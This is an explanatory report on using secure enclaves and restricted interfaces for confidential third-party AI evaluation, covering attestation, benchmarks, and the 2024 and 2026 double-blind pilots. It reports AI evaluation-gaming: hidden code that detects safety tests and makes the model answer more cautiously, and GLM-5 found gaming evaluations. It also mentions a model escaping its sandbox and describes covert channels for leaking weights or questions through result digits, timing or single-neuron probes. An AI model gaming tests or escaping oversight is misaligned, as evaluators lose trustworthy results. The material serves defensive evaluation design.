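The key service is an attractive target, because a thief who controls it can decrypt the weights without breaking into any enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it. The cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but someone who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machine, but it then has to secure that machine and write software that checks attestation reports correctly. If the service runs inside the enclave, the key never exists anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this option effectively required for models that need the RAND Corporation's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5. It is hard to build, though, since some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

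Developers also have to block old versions of the enclave software from receiving the key. A version with a known flaw still produces a valid report, so an attacker could run it, obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. The paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a model needs loading. That should suit an evaluation, which may need the key only once or twice in several days.

### Why others must be able to rebuild the software

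A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. If a user sees the same hash two days in a row, the software hasn't changed, but it might have been copying the user's questions to a hidden file on both days. To rule this out, someone has to read the source code and show that it produces the program with that hash.

Compiling the same source code twice often produces slightly different files, because the compiler may add the date or process files in a different order. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the same source gets an identical file. An outsider can then read the code, build it, compute the measurement and compare it with the one in the attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if only the developer builds the program, the user cannot rule out an added function that reveals the questions. If the cloud company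 builds it, the developer has the same worry about the weights.

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) adds a public log whose entries cannot be removed. The company records the hash of every approved version of its code there, which makes it harder to secretly give one customer a special version. The framework has three levels of review. At the lowest level, the company's own staff review the code. At the middle level, outside reviewers with private access join them, and at the highest, anyone can read the code. The middle level could suit an AI company that refuses to publish the software that runs its models, because outside reviewers could rebuild the software in confidence and sign the result.

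Existing systems fall short of this. Apple publishes the software images for its Private Cloud Compute service, but according to *OpenPcc* it doesn't release enough source code for outsiders to rebuild them. Google publishes neither the software nor the source for its Private AI Compute. The layers underneath also vary in openness. Intel publishes the source of its TDX software with reproducible builds, while AMD's published firmware lacks basic documentation. Most of NVIDIA's confidential-computing software is closed, and Gu and colleagues had to infer how it works from drivers, patents and experiments.

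There is no comparable, scalable way to confirm that every chip matches its published design, though inspectors can examine samples or watch the supply chain. The trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold, therefore always includes parts that users cannot check themselves.

### From processors to GPUs

A processor can run a modest language model without a GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion weights inside Intel enclaves. The largest took about 200 milliseconds a word, too slow to keep up with a person reading. Larger models need GPUs, which are separate devices outside the processor's encrypted memory.

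Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator into the enclave. One uses an accelerator with its own isolation, encryption and attestation. Either the data stays encrypted until it reaches the accelerator, or an enclave on the processor decrypts it and encrypts it again before sending it to the accelerator. The other attaches an ordinary accelerator to the processor's enclave and blocks all other programs from using it. Data then travels between the two chips unencrypted, and they warn that this approach "is not airtight".

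NVIDIA's H100 GPU has built-in protection and works with an enclave on the processor. When the system starts, the GPU and its driver in the virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. To send data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a shared area of ordinary memory. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

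A firewall keeps the rest of the computer out of that region and away from most of the GPU's controls. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading about four million control addresses on an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and the researchers asked NVIDIA why those needed to stay visible. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, so the data there is protected by the firewall and the difficulty of physically probing the chip. Chrapek and colleagues write that NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds memory encryption, but *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes Blackwell's memory as still relying on a firewall.

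Large models also need several GPUs that exchange data constantly, usually over NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections. The H100 leaves this traffic unencrypted, so a cloud company has to give one customer the whole connected group of GPUs and treat the links between them as private. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic, so the company can divide a machine into separate confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB per second between two B300 GPUs in such a group. They also found that attestation didn't cover the software that controls the switches between GPUs, so a customer had to trust the cloud company to run that software honestly.

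### How much slower the model runs

In measurements from 2025 and 2026, the loss in throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, ranges from almost zero to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on a machine rented from Google Cloud. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared standard serving software with versions modified for confidential mode. The table gives each loss as a share of normal throughput.

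| Study | Hardware | Model | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel processor, TDX | Llama 2 | 1,024 tokens in, 128 out | About 5–10% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | Various prompt and batch sizes | 4–8% |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | Llama 3 8B | Various prompt and batch sizes | 4% (median) |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral 7B | 10 requests a second | 15% |
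| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3 30B | 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | GPT-OSS 120B | Light, steady traffic | 1% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Gemma 4 26B | Continuous text generation | 28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3 8B | 16–64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5 72B | 1–32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% |
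| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | 32 requests at once, modified software | About 3% |

Wang and colleagues report their gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed instead of the normal speed.

Secure enclaves hardly slow the arithmetic. On a B300, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed. The delay comes from traffic between the CPU and the GPU, which needs encryption and extra copying. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction to a B200 took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45, about 12 more. vLLM, a widely used serving program, sent roughly 185 instructions each time it generated the next token for a batch of eight requests. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. In a simplified test, bundling a step's instructions into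 a single package cut the extra time to 4%.

Yin and Wang instead trace the delay to a group of small data copies, which took 44 times as long in confidential mode on their B300 and accounted for almost the whole slowdown. Sending instructions accounted for none of it. The studies used different GPUs and models, so each finding may hold for its own system. Both report that software can recover much of the loss. In the B300 test, turning off one vLLM setting, which is meant to overlap copying with computation, recovered 57% of the lost speed.

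None of these studies comes from NVIDIA, but several of the researchers have some connection to the industry. Intel supported the work by Chrapek and colleagues, and the companies behind the two Blackwell studies, Confidential.ai and Phala, work on confidential computing. Most of the B300 figures also come from single runs. The 15–17% losses that Wang and colleagues measured may be the best guide for an evaluator who rents one H100 and doesn't tune the software. Even the worst loss in the table, 39%, would be tolerable for most tests, since it turns a ten-hour run into one of about 16 hours. Interpretability tools are a separate case because they can move far more data between the GPU and the processor.

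Loading a model also takes longer. With vLLM's default loader, a 59 GB model took 287 seconds to load onto a B300 in confidential mode. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by moving several parts of the model at once through separate encrypted channels. The speedup would help a commercial service that often switches models, but an evaluator who loads a model once doesn't need it.

### Models spread over many machines

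The size of the largest model that can run in confidential mode depends mainly on how much GPU memory one machine has. Eight H100s with 80 GB each have 640 GB in total, too little for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, enough for the weights and some working data.

A larger model has to run on several machines. Normally the network card in each machine reads GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this because the card is outside the enclave. To reach a GPU in another machine, data must pass through the first machine's processor, across the network and through the second machine's processor. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second for H100s connected this way, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential mode. Encrypting the network traffic slows the transfer further.

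A newer standard, TDISP, would let the network card join the enclave and restore the direct route. In June 2026 it wasn't yet available on the system Asad and Grunseid tested, and they did not measure a model split between machines. Confidential computing is therefore practical today for a model that fits in one eight-GPU machine, but there is little evidence that it runs larger models at a useful speed. A developer could compress a larger model until it fits, but the evaluator would be testing a different version from the one customers use.

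### What attestation cannot guarantee

Attestation confirms that the approved program is running, but not that the program is harmless. A program with a security hole or a deliberate backdoor still produces the expected measurement. The enclave must decrypt the weights to use them, and the hardware doesn't stop a badly written program from sending them out through its normal communication channel. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to audit the code, and advise including as little third-party software as possible. Limiting third-party software is difficult for AI because a model usually depends on large software libraries, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

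The measurement may not identify the model either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic loading program that works with many models and contains no secrets. The program's measurement stays the same whichever weights it loads, so a developer could swap models without changing the measurement. The loader could hash the weights and add the result to the signed report, so that an evaluator could at least tell whether two tests used the same file.

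Enclaves protect data from being read or altered, but the owner of the machine can still switch it off in the middle of a test.

An enclave does not make its outputs safe to release. Activations that the approved program exports can reveal weights, and encrypting the results on the way out only stops people other than the recipient from reading them. The developer still has to limit what the program may return, and someone has to check the results for dangerous content, such as working instructions for a weapon, before they are passed on.

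## Running a secret test on a secret model

A secure enclave protects its customer from the cloud company that owns the machine. In an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator are both customers, and each also needs protection from the other. The hardware doesn't provide this, because a program running inside the enclave can read whatever the two sides load into it. Whichever side controls that program can copy the other's secret, whether that is the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights.

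The two sides therefore have to agree on the program before either hands anything over. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. One of them starts it in an enclave, and each sends a balance only after checking the attestation report. If Anna has $3 million and Ben has $5 million, Anna learns only that Ben has more than $3 million.

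An AI evaluation is harder to arrange because the parties bring code as well as data. The developer supplies the software that runs the model, and the evaluator supplies software that sends the questions and often marks the answers. Either program may contain trade secrets, so the two sides can't always read each other's code to approve it.

### From mock versions to deletion

PySyft, an open-source Python library from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the exchange. People usually need to see data before they can write code to analyse it, so OpenMined uses mock data. A mock biology test has the same columns as the real one but invented questions, and a mock model accepts and returns text in the right format without using the real weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an earlier use at Dailymotion, a French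 video platform. Researchers wrote their code on mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed the code before letting it run on real recommendation records.

A double-blind evaluation with PySyft goes through these steps:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents an enclave. The party that rents it can switch it off but has no other special powers.
2. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation report and checks it.
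3. Each side can upload a mock model or a mock test, which the other downloads and uses to write its code. They can skip this step if both use a standard format.
4. Each side submits its code, and they settle who will receive the results.
5. Both sides review the code and approve or reject it.
6. The developer sends the real weights and the evaluator sends the real questions, each through its own encrypted channel.
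7. The enclave runs the approved code, sends the results to the agreed party and shuts down.

The parties can also upload their real files before the final approval, as in the 2026 version, but this is safe only if the enclave refuses to run unapproved code. If the hardware works, deletion doesn't depend on anyone's promise, because the chip destroys the enclave's memory key when the enclave stops.

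Joint approval gives the developer a veto. Beers and Toner point out that in every deployment up to then, the model's owner could refuse any research question. A developer can therefore block an unwelcome test without seeing its questions.

Approval also depends on reviewers noticing harmful code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws, describes a serious weakness in PySyft versions up to 0.9.5. The server ran approved code inside its own process, with no automatic check for dangerous operations and no proper isolation. If a reviewer missed one harmful line, its author could take over the whole server, which in a double-blind evaluation would hold the other side's secrets. The 2026 tests used version 0.10, which GitLab doesn't list as affected.

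### Hiding part of the code

Trask and colleagues propose a way for each side to hide some of its code from the other. Any program is built from smaller operations, and the most basic ones aren't secret. A language model's software mostly multiplies and adds tables of numbers, using standard functions from public libraries such as PyTorch. The secret is how the developer combines these functions. The developer can therefore black out the sensitive lines, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that they call only functions on an agreed list. The list excludes every function that can send data over a network or write it somewhere from which it could leave the enclave.

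For the small network in the first section, the list would need only three functions: multiply, add and take the larger of two numbers. The evaluator would know that the hidden lines used only these functions, but not how the developer had arranged them.

If the list and the checking tool are both sound, hidden code can't send data out directly. Python code is hard to check, though, because a program can build a function's name while it runs and then call that function. The list also has to cover every permitted function's side effects, and large libraries contain thousands of functions.

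Even a perfect list leaves some indirect ways to leak the weights. Suppose the evaluator's hidden scoring code can read the weights, and the model's true score is 0.812. Using only arithmetic, the code takes a weight stored as the whole number 37, divides it by a million and adds it to the score. The enclave reports 0.812037, and the evaluator reads the weight from the last digits. An openly visible step that rounds every score to three decimal places would remove those digits, so the list of functions works only together with a limit on what leaves the enclave. Keeping the model in a separate program that returns only text is a stronger defence, because the scoring code then has no access to the weights.

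The developer's hidden code could leak the test in a similar way, because it has to read the questions to answer them. It could do an extra minute of unnecessary multiplication whenever a question mentions smallpox, and anyone who can see when the job finishes would learn something about the test. If the developer also receives the final score, the code could deliberately answer a particular question wrong as a signal. Sending results only to the evaluator prevents the leak through the score, but preventing the timing leak would require hiding how long each job takes.

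The list of functions also does nothing to stop cheating. Hidden code that can compare pieces of text can recognise a likely safety test and make the model answer more cautiously. The evaluator would then get a misleading result even though the questions stayed secret. Restricting hidden code helps prevent the simplest thefts, but it doesn't replace reading the code.

### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined first tried this procedure with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute, using a public model and public data. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old language model, as a stand-in for its own models. AISI provided five rows of CAMEL-bio, a collection of biology questions and answers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestation.

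*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. Beers and Toner write, less exactly, that the run took "under two hours".

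The pilot's organisers treated the 27 minutes as the main finding. A fixed test needs approval only once, but an evaluator who revises the code ten times would need about four and a half hours of joint meetings at the same pace. The time could be lower, because small changes are quick to review, or much higher, because a leading model's software is far longer than a script for GPT-2. The organisers also planned to judge the method by how long each organisation took to get internal permission, but published no figure. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the lock icon that web browsers show for secure sites.

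The procedure was designed to keep only the weights and the questions secret. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the external researcher could see the full architecture of GPT-2. The pilot showed that a government body and an AI company could agree on a computation and run it together, but it provided little evidence about security because all the material was public and nobody had a reason to attack the system.

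### Results that outsiders can check

In the 2024 pilot, only the participants had grounds to trust the result. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, designed at the University of Cambridge, that would also give regulators and customers evidence for trusting a result. The auditor agrees on the test code and questions with a regulator, and the developer doesn't need to see either. The enclave runs the test code in a sandbox, an isolated area that restricts what a program can access, and produces one overall result. It then signs a statement linking that result to hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

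When a customer wants to use the model, a new enclave loads the weights, hashes them and stops if the hash doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer then comes with a signed statement connecting it to the audited model and its score. A developer could no longer submit one model for testing and secretly sell another, at least to customers who check the statements. But the developer would have to run its public service inside enclaves, and every change to the weights would require a new audit.

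The prototype used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves without a GPU, so the researchers had to compress a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model outside the enclave and the uncompressed model on a GPU.

| | Enclave, four processor cores | No enclave, four processor cores | No enclave, GPU |
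|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. The enclave's protection accounts for little of the difference, since it slowed the processor by only 10%. The enclave more than doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the remaining gap comes from the lack of a GPU. The paper describes the prototype as 21.7 times as expensive as a GPU, but that ratio matches the run without an enclave, and the ratio with the enclave is about 48.

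Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPU enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times. That now looks pessimistic, because the H100 measurements in the previous section showed throughput losses of 4% to 17%.

The design adds a step for models that are too large for an enclave. One enclave compresses the full model and signs a statement that proves the smaller version came from it, and another enclave then audits the smaller version. The statement doesn't prove that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, the full model scored 7.5 points higher on general knowledge, although its longer context window may account for part of the difference.

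The parties also have to trust the maker of the enclave, which was Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from several makers, so that anyone who trusts at least one of them can rely on the result. However, each extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any enclave could expose both.

ManaTEE, an open-source system that TikTok started in 2024, solves a narrower problem. The developer loads its model into an enclave, and both sides agree on a test script. The enclave runs the script and signs the results, along with a fresh random number and hashes of the model and the script. Sun and Choi write in *ManaTEE* that the system works with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running standard benchmarks.

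Because the developer has to agree to the script, ManaTEE is better suited to proving a score on a known test than to keeping a test secret. A company could use it to convince a customer that a benchmark result isn't faked. Sun and Choi say that even a malicious script can't extract the model, but a script that can read the weights could hide them in the digits of its results. They give no scores or timings, so ManaTEE's cost and speed can't be compared with those of the other systems.

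### The 2026 tests of Gemini

Bucknall and colleagues reviewed the available methods in March 2025 and concluded that evaluators' privacy was the most neglected part of the problem. The first tests to protect real secrets on both sides came the following year. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a Gemini model in this way. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first and Singapore's AI Safety Institute second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

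The main purpose was to keep test questions out of training data. Trask and colleagues' detailed technical report on the tests cites an earlier study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Contracts and promises not to store prompts don't fully prevent leaks, because a company can accidentally add the questions to its own training data.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive member of the Gemini family. Google loaded its uncompressed weights into an enclave on Google Cloud with an Intel processor and one H100. Google's own server software ran the model and exchanged messages with other programs on the same machine. PySyft managed the approvals.

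AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had ever processed, and their writers worked under strict confidentiality agreements. The topics included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

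In ordinary AILuminate tests, a cloud service sends private prompts to the tested system one at a time, and a group of AI models grades the answers, as MLCommons' *Technical Users* explains. In the Gemini test, by contrast, AVERI decrypted the answers and its staff graded them. The paper's overview diagram shows only overall scores leaving the enclave, but its description of the experiment makes clear that AVERI received the answers themselves. Seeing the answers let the staff tell a refusal from a mistake, but it released more information than overall scores would have.

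Trask and colleagues report no scores and don't say how many prompts they used. They also didn't measure how much the enclave slowed the model, and took their figure of less than 5% from a 2023 NVIDIA article. Readers can tell that the tests ran, but not how safe the model was or whether ordinary testing would have given a different result.

The paper gives more detail on the set-up's weaknesses. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only functions from public libraries would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's code stayed secret and was not restricted to the approved list. AVERI could not inspect all of it or rely on the list to contain it. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

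Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and confirm that its measurement matched. Google publishes the source code and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

These weaknesses affect AVERI much more than Google, whose weights stayed in its own cloud under its own software. AVERI had to trust Google as the model's developer, the owner of the machine, the supplier of the operating system and the verifier of the attestation. The usual argument for enclaves is that a cloud company would have to conspire with the chip maker to read a customer's data. That still applies to reading the enclave's memory from outside, but not to the uninspected Google code that handled AVERI's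 prompts inside it.

The set-up made an accidental leak of the prompts to Google much less likely than in a test through Google's API, because the prompts never passed through Google's normal systems in readable form. A deliberate leak would have required Google to plant code for the purpose. There is no sign that it did, but AVERI couldn't have ruled this out from the attestation report and the code it was allowed to see. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Google and OpenMined both announced, which was that Google could not see the prompts. No outside group has published a check of the system. All the organisations in the project contributed authors to the paper, and half of the 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

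The tests also don't show whether the enclave ran the same model that Google's customers use, and the paper describes no comparison between the two. AVERI could have compared them roughly by sending the same non-secret prompts to the enclave and to Google's public service, although a model's answers vary somewhat between runs. A public log like the one in *Attestable Audits* would give better evidence, but only if Google also served its customers from enclaves.

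Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could one day help test models that are skilled at hacking. They suggest that if such a model changed its weights or its test environment, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. Ordinary attestation doesn't work this way, because it records software only as it loads. They also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its report, and a model that broke out of its sandbox might be able to do the same. Stopping such a model would require continuous checks while it runs.

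Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one GPU, but the largest models need many machines. As a next step, Trask and colleagues propose spreading enclaves across many machines and encrypting the links between them. The organisers of the 2024 pilot had already warned that such a cluster might leak information about a model through the timing of messages between its GPUs.

The evaluators in all these pilots saw only the models' text output, and none of them read activations, calculated gradients or fine-tuned a model. The same enclave could run code that does these things, but the evaluator would need to know enough about the model's structure to write that code, and the developer would have to decide which internal numbers could leave the enclave. In the 2024 rehearsal, the model's structure was public. For a closed model, the pilot's organisers suggested using NNsight, a tool for working with a model's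 internals, so that a researcher could propose an experiment without learning the whole architecture.

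## Studying a model's internals through a restricted interface

An evaluator can study a model's activations and gradients without holding its weights. The evaluator sends a description of the experiment to the host, which operates the machine that holds the model. The host runs the experiment and returns only the results that the rules allow.

In the small network from the first section, the request with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 gave activations of 1 and 5 and a score of −3, so the chatbot refused. An evaluator could send the instruction "run this request, add 2 to h₁ and return the score" and would receive a score of 1. The chatbot now answers, which shows that h₁ influences the refusal. But the returned score also reveals the weight on h₁, which must be 2 because adding 2 to h₁ raised the score by 4. If the host returned only "answered", the evaluator would learn nearly as much about the refusal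 but much less about the weight. Most of the difficulty in designing such an interface is choosing what to return.

### From structured access to research access

The idea grew out of a debate about how developers should release AI. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people use a model, usually through a cloud service, instead of publishing it. People can then use the model as a tool without receiving the weights file, which anyone who had it could copy.

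Holding back only part of the information tends to fail. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate text with it until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

Shevlane wrote mainly about preventing misuse, but suggested that academics could run interpretability tests on private models in the same way. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asked how little access outside researchers could have and still do their work. They distinguished between sampling a model's outputs, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it, and called for interfaces that show more than commercial ones do.

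### How an experiment reaches the model

NNsight, an open-source tool, provides such an interface for models whose weights are already public. A researcher writes ordinary-looking Python code. Before running anything, NNsight turns the code into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and saves it as a text file (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024, *NNsight and NDIF*). Some connections read a value from the model and others write a changed value back. The host merges the graph with the model's own computation, runs both together and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

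The graph must not contain loops. An experiment on the small network could read h₁ and use it to change y, but it couldn't use y to change h₁ in the same run, because the model computes y from h₁.

In one example in the paper, three lines of code set three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while the model reads "The truth is the". This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

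The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service supported by the US National Science Foundation, runs these graphs on models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Its founders wanted to help researchers who couldn't afford to run large models themselves. They surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%.

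NDIF keeps the activations on its own machines mainly for speed. In an earlier system, Petals, researchers had to download an activation to change it, then send it back. NDIF makes the change on the server and can return a single summary number, an arrangement that would also suit a developer worried about theft.

NDIF also protects the shared model from damage by having users work on a copy of the weights. But since the weights are public, NDIF has no reason to stop a graph from saving them. The developer of a closed model would have to add that control. A developer that also keeps the model's structure secret would have to change how researchers write their experiments, because NNsight first downloads a skeleton of the model that shows its structure without the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to offer the system on closed models.

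Anthropic's employees have used an internal tool called Garçon, which is more flexible because it runs whatever code the researcher writes. This makes it unsafe for several people to share one running model, so each user needs a separate one. Arbitrary code is also much harder to check than a graph, so Garçon suits colleagues better than outsiders.

### Training a probe for deception

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's activations reveal when it is lying. Asking the model is unreliable if it can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about the risk of losing control of a model. The evaluator therefore trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, in these steps:

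1. The evaluator sends 1,000 transcripts, half of them containing a lie by the model, along with the correct labels.
2. The host runs the model on each transcript and records the activations in one layer.
3. A program on the host's machine trains the probe on 800 of the transcripts.
4. The program tests the probe on the other 200.
5. The host returns the accuracy and deletes the activations.

The simplest kind of probe compares averages. Take a layer with only two activations. Two honest transcripts give (3, 1) and (1, 1), which average (2, 1). Two lies give (1, 5) and (1, 3), which average (1, 4). Subtracting the honest average from the lying one gives (−1, 3), so the probe computes

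score = −h₁ + 3h₂

The honest average scores 1 and the lying average scores 11, so the probe labels anything above the midpoint, 6, a lie. The program then tests the probe on four new transcripts. Two lies with activations (2, 3) and (1, 4) score 7 and 11, and an honest transcript with (2, 2) scores 4, so the probe gets these right. Another honest transcript, with (0, 3), scores 9, so the probe wrongly labels it a lie. The evaluator receives only the probe's accuracy, 75%.

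In a large model, the layer might have 8,192 activations per token, each taking two bytes. If every transcript has 100 tokens, the activations for 1,000 transcripts fill 1.6 GB. The accuracy on 200 transcripts can take only 201 values, so it carries less than 8 bits of information.

A single accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the probe may have learned to recognise a topic or writing style that is common among the lies. An evaluator can guard against this by including honest transcripts on the same topics and harmless role-play. Receiving the probe's classification of each transcript also helps. This takes only 200 bits for 200 transcripts, and the evaluator, who already has the text, can see exactly which ones the probe got wrong. A low score is even harder to interpret, because another layer or a better probe might have worked.

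An evaluator who can supply their own probe could also abuse this interface by submitting one that reads a single neuron, along with a single transcript. From the reported "accuracy", the evaluator could tell whether that neuron's activation was above a chosen threshold. By halving the range of possible values each time, they could find a two-byte activation in 16 experiments. Stealing a large model this way would be too slow to be practical, but the host should still require a minimum number of transcripts and keep a running total of everything it returns.

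The interface by itself protects only the weights. If it runs on the developer's ordinary servers, it doesn't hide the transcripts or prove that the right model ran.

### The Pour Demain design

Alejandro Tlaie Boria, then at the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, proposed solving both problems by putting the interface inside a secure enclave. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, had already argued that evaluators of general-purpose AI need to look beyond a model's outputs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which Tlaie Boria presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines confidential computing to hide the weights and the tests, a standard interface that lets the evaluator analyse the model without seeing raw weights, and a controlled egress pipeline that limits what information leaves the enclave.

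The interface offers four kinds of operation, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*:

- Activation capture records the numbers inside the model, as in the probe example.
- Steering changes those numbers during a run, to see how the model's behaviour changes.
- Expert-routing analysis shows which sub-networks of a "mixture of experts" model each token passes through. The evaluator might find that some are active only for questions about viruses.
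- Input gradients show how strongly each part of the prompt affects the output. An evaluator can use them to find the words that triggered a refusal, or to search for a jailbreak.

These operations differ in how much they reveal, so the egress pipeline can't treat them all alike. If each token passes through 8 of 256 sub-networks, the choice for one token in one layer fits into 8 bytes, compared with about 16,000 bytes for the activations in the example above. Raw gradients need the most caution because they can reveal weights even faster than activations do. Charnock and colleagues write that interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers can reduce this risk. A search for jailbreaks could use the gradients inside the enclave and export only the prompts that worked.

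The design includes three hosting arrangements that distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one may accept another. Whoever owns the machines can switch them off and physically access the hardware. If the developer owns them, the weights never leave its premises, but the evaluator's secrets are in a building that the developer controls. A neutral host removes that problem but adds another place where the weights could be stolen.

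Tlaie Boria's paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production and the interface as a concrete design that still needs building and testing. Pour Demain has since tried out part of the design. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that, in its technical brief, Pour Demain demonstrated the access controls and ran an existing interpretability tool, vLLM-Lens, inside enclaves. In November 2026, OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026) still listed a European pilot as a proposal.

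### The 2026 feasibility test

The UK AI Security Institute developed vLLM-Lens, an add-on to the serving program vLLM. The evaluator adds an instruction to an ordinary request, such as "return the activations from layer 21" or "add these numbers in layer 21". vLLM processes many people's requests together, so the add-on tracks which tokens belong to each request and applies an instruction only to that request's tokens.

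The tool works on very large models. *vLLM-Lens*, the post that announced it, reports running three lie-detection probes on 371 role-playing samples. This took 5 minutes 43 seconds on GLM-5, which has 745 billion weights, and 4 minutes 26 seconds on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion. Testing at this scale matters because, according to the post, researchers had found GLM-5 gaming evaluations but did not see this behaviour in smaller models.

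For the feasibility test, Pour Demain ran vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. The test used one machine with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, rented from Tinfoil, a company that sells confidential computing. The GPUs have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the weights at one byte each but not at two, so the model must have run in a compressed format.

McCann-Sayles and Verma reported on Tinfoil's blog that the test took 33–38% longer under confidential computing. Their breakdown lists 33.4% for GLM-5.1 and, separately, 38.3%, which appears to be for another model. The timings in seconds also seem to come from that other model.

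| Set-up | Time without confidential mode | Time with it | Extra time | Extra time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM, with recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary vLLM, without recorded instructions | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | Not given |
| vLLM-Lens, without recorded instructions | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

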